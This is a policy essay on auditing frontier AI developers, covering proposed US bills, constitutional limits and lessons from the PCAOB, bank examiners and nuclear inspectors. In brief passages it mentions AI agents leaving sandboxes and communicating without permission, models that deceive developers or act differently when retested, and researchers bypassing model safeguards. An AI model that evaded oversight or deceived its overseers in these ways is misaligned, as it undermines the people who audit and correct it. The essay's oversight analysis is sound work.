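The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, review AI models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Before releasing a model the bill covers, or a substantially modified version of one, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. Under President Trump's June executive order, by contrast, participation is voluntary.

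The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government didn't finish on time, according to MeriTalk.

This default protects a company from an agency that sits on its application indefinitely, but it also means the government could let a dangerous model through because it has too few staff. If the 30 days began before the developer had handed over everything the NSA needed, a company could respond slowly and wait for the period to end. The 30 days should therefore start only when the submission is complete, and an official should have to sign a public notice whenever a model is released unreviewed.

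The workload looks manageable for a well-staffed team. If five developers each made a major release every 110 days, the interval that Gomez and colleagues report, the NSA would receive about 17 models a year. It would have one or two under review at any time if each review took 30 days, and nearly three if each took 60. Reviews of modified versions would add to the workload. A 60-day review would take up more than half the time between a developer's releases, although the developer could continue other work while waiting.

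Gottheimer says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His point about clearances is good, because testing whether a model can help with nuclear weapons may require classified information. His point about capacity is weaker, since the government would probably recruit from the same small group of people. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it collects foreign intelligence and can use undisclosed software flaws, so it might prefer not to disclose a flaw that a model had found. Sending a copy of the NSA's findings to a separate civilian body could guard against this.

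The review would not directly examine whether a model deceives its developer or escapes control. As with the June order, a company might avoid the review by using a model only internally.

### When a public body should do the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine regimes to work out which AI audits governments should conduct themselves. The answer depends on how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information is and how expensive it is to verify a company's claims. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in grey-box and white-box audits of models where safety is critical. Private auditors under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security, which have established markets in other industries.

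It makes sense for the government to run white-box tests, because they expose a company's most valuable secrets and a company has less influence over an examiner it can't replace. The case for leaving security audits to private firms is less clear, because the audit reports are also sensitive, but a government would gain little by building from scratch the skills these firms already have.

None of the US proposals follows this division closely. The FRONTIER Act would have private IVOs do almost all the examining, while the American AI Security Act would have the NSA run a few national-security tests and would not have the rest of the company examined. A combined law could have IVOs review records and governance while CAISI or its successor ran the white-box tests. The EU's rules allow a mixture of official and outside examiners, because the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate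 a model on its behalf.

### Too few experts, and fewer independent ones

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. The $100 million a year for CAISI in the draft bill would pay for part of that. If CAISI spent half of it on staff who each cost $400,000 a year, it could employ 125 people, who would also have duties besides audits.

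The number of people working inside companies is much smaller. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is right if an audit means checking the whole company. A small team can still answer a narrow question well, as three people did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but if it reports nothing on other subjects, that doesn't mean there are no problems there.

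Because of the shortage, the FRONTIER Act would not require very large developers to hire an IVO until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. This delay avoids a rush of unqualified auditors, but if nobody qualified, the requirement would never take effect.

Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether that person has had a contract with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI should last until about March 2027, so the Commission would have to consider it until at least March 2028. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is wise because the people with the most experience of frontier models usually got it by working with the companies that make them.

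A better safeguard against capture (when an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees) would be to stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. A public body could instead charge every developer a fee, assign auditors to companies and rotate them. Auditors would still depend on companies for experience, but no company could reward a lenient report with another contract. Public inspectors need similar safeguards, since a testing institute's staff may hope to work for a developer later.

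### The June directive against Anthropic

Opponents of government audits worry that officials could use their access to punish companies they dislike or favour ones they like. The most relevant US example, the export-control directive of June 2026, supports only part of that worry.

*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the directive as an "is-informed letter" from the Commerce Department. The department uses such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for exports that might not otherwise require one. According to Mills, the department acted after researchers found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The department had issued a broader rule on weights in January 2025 but dropped it before companies had to comply.

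The directive shows that federal officials can already restrict a single company's models without an audit law, and with less scrutiny than the FRONTIER Act would require. Export-control law exempts these decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, although a company can still bring a constitutional challenge. The government doesn't normally publish such letters, so rivals, customers and the public may not learn its full reasons.

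It does not show that officials misused information from an audit. Mills says researchers found the weakness, and nothing in that account suggests that Anthropic's voluntary testing agreement with CAISI played any part. There is also too little public evidence to say that the motive was political, and safeguards that people can bypass are a real security problem.

Researchers have found ways around the safeguards on many companies' models, so it is still fair to ask whether the department treated comparable models alike. A restriction on foreigners is also an odd remedy for a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could exploit the same fault. The restriction would make more sense if the department's main concern was foreign governments.

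The directive matters for audits because CAISI is part of the department that controls exports. A developer could reasonably fear that showing a weakness to CAISI's testers would lead to a letter from the department's export control officials. The FRONTIER Act would also send IVO reports to that department. To reduce the risk, Congress could bar testers from passing findings to other officials except through a written referral that the developer could see and challenge.

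The Act's procedure for emergency orders has some of these protections. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, the company could get an expedited hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy. The Act would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could cite a different ground, such as foreign policy, and send an export-control letter instead.

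Officials could also misuse an audit by suppressing a bad finding about a company they favour. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by allowing state attorneys general to receive the IVOs' reports and seek penalties themselves, even if federal officials ignore a warning.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the private parts of a business without consent. A judge can issue the warrant without evidence of a violation if the inspection follows a neutral plan, such as visiting every developer above a certain size once a year.

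The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the government must have a substantial interest, the inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, despite their long history of regulation. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation, so Congress shouldn't count on courts to add it.

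*Patel* also requires that a business normally have a chance to contest a demand for its records, before a neutral decision-maker, before it can be penalized for refusing. This would be a small burden for most audits. The auditor could demand documents or model access, and the company could ask a judge to narrow the demand. Courts generally enforce an agency's demand for records if the agency has the authority to make it, the demand is reasonably specific and the records are relevant. An auditor who feared that a company would destroy evidence could seek a warrant without notifying the company first.

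Using private auditors might not avoid Fourth Amendment rules. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railway companies because the government had encouraged and taken part in the testing. A court could treat an independent verification organisation (IVO) similarly, since federal law would require its assessments and send the results to officials. Embedded evaluators raise fewer difficulties because the company has consented to their presence.

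The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts most readily accept rules that make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, a standard from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It found that these reports would make companies express opinions on controversial subjects.

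Under these cases, a requirement to report that an agent left its sandbox on 3 May should be fairly safe, but it would be much easier to challenge in court a rule making a company publicly call its own model a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two because it would require developers to post an IVO's critical opinion on their own websites. Congress could reduce the legal risk by having the Commerce Department publish the report instead, so that readers don't mistake the IVO's opinion for the company's.

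Reviews before release also raise a First Amendment question if courts treat a model, or its output, as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. People can't read a model's weights the way they read source code, so the case doesn't settle whether releasing a model counts as speech.

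If it does, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) would matter. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide within a short fixed period, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The American AI Security Act would come closer to meeting the first requirement because it limits reviews to 60 days and lets developers release a model if the review is late. To meet the others, Congress would probably need to add a fast route to a judge and require the government to justify any continued delay.

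## What financial audit, bank examination and nuclear inspection show

US law already gives outsiders access to the private records of public companies, banks and nuclear plants. Private accounting firms audit company accounts, much as independent verification organisations would assess AI developers under the FRONTIER Act. Government examiners read banks' internal files, and government inspectors work inside nuclear plants every day, with access like that of an evaluator embedded at an AI developer. All three regimes have run for decades, so there is evidence of what they catch and miss.

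### Enron and its auditor

A US public company must publish annual accounts with an opinion from an independent accounting firm, which the company chooses and pays. The firm tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and checks the company's own controls. It then states whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances under accounting rules.

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and they decided to keep it. Fees could reach $100 million a year, according to a record of the meeting. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped one of its specialists, Carl Bass, from advising on the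 account. Bass had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In November, Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

Andersen staff destroyed documents about Enron, and a jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost almost all its clients.

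More access would probably not have prevented this audit from failing. Andersen's own specialist had seen enough to object, and the firm had a financial reason to overrule him.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requires the lead partner to hand the audit over to another partner after five years. A committee of the company's independent directors, rather than its executives, now hires the auditor and sets its fee, which the company still pays. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the auditors.

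### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. In 2024, it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). The PCAOB's most serious type of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", usually means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still be right.

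PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers parts of 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 for their apparent risk, 12 at random, and four for a team that examines particular topics. Eight of the 48 had Part I.A deficiencies, and none of the other 16 did. The report lists no client that corrected its accounts as a result, compared with one in each of the previous two years.

PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's files and whatever the client has published. They have no direct access to the client's managers or books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. It would face the same limit unless the law also let it test the developer's models.

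The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The figures through 2024 come from Thomson Reuters and the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The "Big Four" are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which together audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market.

| Inspection year | Big Four | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
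| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | 13% at the six largest firms |

In the 2025 results, Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5%, while BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms by size after the Big Four, had rates of 34% and 33%, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The Center for Audit Quality (2026), the auditors' own association, gives the combined figure as 13%, from 312 audits. Audits of brokerage firms did much worse, with PCAOB staff finding faults in 66% of those they inspected that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

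The fall from 26% to 8% could reflect better audits, a selection of easier audits or more lenient inspectors. The PCAOB warns against comparing the rates over time because it chooses mostly risky audits and changes its focus from year to year.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have been lenient. EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and then 5%, and the post puts the odds of the last drop happening by chance at one in 6,000. The previous year, all four firms' inspection reports carried the same date, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Firms can contest draft findings before the PCAOB publishes them, so the later dates may mean that PwC and EY did so successfully. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, since the process is secret.

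The suspicion is at least reasonable, because the PCAOB has been under political pressure. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, though the Senate removed the provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY (SEC, 2026). The blog post cites no evidence that he influenced EY's report, but it suggests that Congress ask whether former Big Four staff stayed out of decisions about their old firms.

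The PCAOB's budget is shrinking too. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the SEC cut the budget by 9.4% for 2026, to $362.1 million, and that the PCAOB has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still clear. In September 2026, the PCAOB also dropped a planned requirement for the largest firms to have an outsider review their quality control. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* calls this one of two especially thorny provisions. The rest of the quality control standard takes effect on 15 December.

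An AI equivalent could publish how many findings it removed or softened between each draft and the final report. This could reveal at least one kind of leniency, even if the details stayed confidential.

A study by Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) is better evidence than the deficiency rates that inspection improves audits. Some countries used to block the PCAOB from inspecting their accounting firms, so among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, he could compare those open to inspection with those that weren't. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The comparison wasn't randomised, and other differences between the countries could explain some of these results.

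### Changing who pays

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year randomised experiment on auditors' incentives with 473 plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

Half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

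- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports implied that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they had picked a number that passed. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

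This is the strongest evidence that an auditor's incentives change what she reports and how the company behaves. It doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because the researchers introduced several changes together. The repeat measurements may explain much of the effect, and they would be the hardest part to copy for AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but a model may behave differently when a second auditor repeats a test. A regulator could more easily have the second auditor recheck facts, such as which version of the model the first one tested.

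The same four economists ran another experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They more than doubled how often randomly chosen plants were inspected, but average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator was already sending inspectors to the plants it suspected of the worst pollution, so the extra visits mostly found smaller violations that it rarely punished. More frequent AI audits could have little effect too if they examine the wrong systems or nobody acts on the results.

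Regulated companies usually pay for their own oversight. Fees on public companies and brokers fund most of the PCAOB, banks pay assessments to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and nuclear operators pay fees to their regulator. These companies can't replace an inspector they dislike, as Enron could have replaced its auditor.

### What bank examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners can read nearly everything in a bank, including loan files, risk models and board minutes. Federal law generally requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller healthy banks, and teams of examiners monitor large banks all year. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They give the bank written findings, and if it doesn't fix a serious problem, their agency can issue an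 order, fine the bank or remove its executives. Banks also file the suspicious activity reports described earlier, but examiners can investigate without waiting for one.

Bank examination ratings and findings are confidential, and the bank is not allowed to publish them. One reason is that news of a bad rating could make depositors withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered.

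Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The bank put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, examiners made six findings about the bank's liquidity in November 2021. They criticised its management and risk controls in 2022 and began preparing an enforcement agreement that August.

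Federal Reserve supervisors were still preparing an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed on 10 March 2023. Depositors had withdrawn $42 billion the day before and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had not made it fix known weaknesses quickly enough. They kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus. California's banking regulator, which shared responsibility, reached a similar conclusion about itself. The review also blamed a shift towards lighter supervision under earlier leadership. Michael Barr, who wrote it, was judging his predecessor's policy, so that claim deserves more caution than the list of unresolved findings.

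Congress had tried to prevent this kind of delay with a 1991 law that requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank stayed above those levels until the run because the rules let it leave most of its bond losses out of the capital calculation. An automatic trigger for AI would fail in the same way if it relied on a test that missed the problem.

Bank supervision seems to reduce risk on average. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared these banks with similar ones that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks with more supervision had less risky loans and less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

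A bank's rating also depends on who examines it. Agarwal and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. If two teams of AI auditors took turns inspecting one developer, a regulator could compare their findings in the same way to spot a lenient team.

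The case for keeping bank findings secret is weak when applied to AI. Customers who learned that a developer had left a safeguard unrepaired might cancel their subscriptions, but that wouldn't make the model more dangerous the way a run weakens a bank. As a compromise, regulators could follow the PCAOB, which keeps its criticisms of an accounting firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then. A developer might make three major releases in that time, so an AI rule would need a much shorter period, and the published findings would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

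### Resident inspectors and Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and has normally kept at least two at each site. They live nearby, walk through the plant, watch tests, read maintenance records and attend meetings. NRC rules require the operator to give them free office space and, once they have met the security and radiation requirements, the same immediate, unescorted access as a regular employee. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC has limited each posting to seven years to keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect.

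The NRC can also shut a plant. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after receiving information that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

The NRC hesitated to shut down Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles on their reactor lids, the agency asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect for cracks by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it closed for refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February 2002.

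In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had raised the chance of core damage by about six in 1,000 over the preceding year.

The corrosion had taken years and left visible signs. Rust-coloured acid deposits had built up on the lid, and filters in the building's air monitors kept clogging. GAO's 2004 report on the case found that NRC inspectors had known of some of these signs but did not recognise what they meant or fully report them. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good operator, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions.

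FirstEnergy had misled the NRC as well. In 2006, its nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, and agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC's inspector general also criticised the agency for letting the plant's finances influence the delay. He concluded that officials had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The NRC's chairman rejected those criticisms.

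Nuclear plants' longer record is better. Every year the NRC reviews plant events, including those that operators report in event notifications, and singles out any that raised the chance of core damage by more than one in 1,000. It identified no other such event in the two decades after Davis-Besse. Resident inspectors deserve some of the credit, but so do better equipment and maintenance, and their effects are hard to separate.

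### Comparing the regimes with AI

| Feature | Company audits | Bank examination | Nuclear inspection | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | Capital and liquidity rules, plus judgement | Licence conditions and a numerical safety goal | Mostly developers' own policies |
| Object of inspection | Accounts for a finished year | A balance sheet that can change in days | A reactor that runs for decades | Models replaced within months, and safeguards that can change overnight |
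| Inspectors | Licensed accountants | Career examiners | Engineers trained and qualified by the NRC | A few specialists with no common qualification |
| Secrecy | Opinion public, working papers private | Ratings and findings confidential | Most safety findings public, security details withheld | Mostly set by contract |
| Power to stop operations | None for the auditor, though regulators can bar her firm | Orders, restrictions and closure | Immediate shutdown | Restriction or withdrawal in the EU, no general power in the US |

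A nuclear inspector who misses corrosion one year may find it the next. But OpenAI's agents were communicating without permission a day after the company restarted its tests. Inspections as infrequent as nuclear ones could still work for an AI company's governance, which Gomez and colleagues expect to change least often, but not for its models.

Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work on access controls and monitoring, so the shortage of inspectors mainly affects tests of the models themselves. But Davis-Besse's inspectors were trained engineers, and they still missed what the rust meant. A resident inspector at an AI developer would need regular contact with residents at other developers to learn which small anomalies had turned out to matter elsewhere.

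Secrecy can slow enforcement as well as hide findings. By law, the PCAOB must keep its cases against auditors confidential until they settle or reach a final decision. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant has said accounting firms "slow roll" these cases to put off disclosure for years. An AI law that kept cases secret until they ended would give developers the same reason to delay.

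Officials had the power to stop operations at Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse but didn't use it in time because they waited for more proof. A law could make stopping the default for the most serious AI findings. A developer that hadn't repaired a failed safeguard within, say, 14 days would have to stop the affected use unless a named official signed a public explanation for letting it continue. This rule would sometimes halt a harmless system, so it should apply only to failures that could plausibly lead to grave harm. Halting an internal research agent for two weeks is also much cheaper than shutting down a power station.

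### Checking facts without a measure of acceptable risk

The comparison with accounting is limited because AI has no similar standard for a correct answer. Accounting rules specify how a company must value unsold goods and when it may count a sale as revenue. Accountants still argue over estimates, but the rules narrow the dispute enough for an inspector to say that a figure is wrong. There is no comparable rule for how often a model may deceive its developer or how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

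In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a limit on acceptable risk: reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets this goal from decades of data on how often pumps, valves and pipes fail. AI developers have no agreed goal and no comparable failure data. An auditor who declared a frontier model "safe" would therefore be giving her own view of how much risk society should accept, as well as a technical finding.

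Supporters of AI audits reply that auditors can begin with facts. An auditor can check many of a developer's claims without deciding how much risk is acceptable. For example, she could use computing records to check a claim that the developer ran every test in its safety policy before a release, and configuration logs to check a claim that its biological-weapons filter covered all customers in June. If the developer says that no agent under test could reach the internet, she could try to get out of the sandbox herself.

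A developer could pass such an audit more easily by making vague claims, just as it can pass a compliance audit more easily by adopting a weak safety policy. A legislature could prevent this by listing the claims every large developer must make, such as which models it runs internally and which safeguards it has switched off. Danger can also persist when the facts are accurate, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners had documented many of the weaknesses before the run.

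Nuclear inspection suggests a way to go further without first settling how much risk is acceptable. The NRC had resident inspectors for several years before it adopted its safety goal, and they enforced specific licence conditions. One condition at Davis-Besse allowed no leakage through the metal boundary that contains the reactor's cooling water. An inspector who found a leak could apply that condition without calculating the probability of an accident.

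AI law could use similar rules. It could forbid developers from testing hacking agents on a network with any route to the internet, or from running an internal agent that can edit its own logs. Legislators would still have to decide which rules are worth imposing, and would sometimes choose badly. But an auditor could establish whether a developer had broken a rule, and the developer could dispute the finding with evidence.
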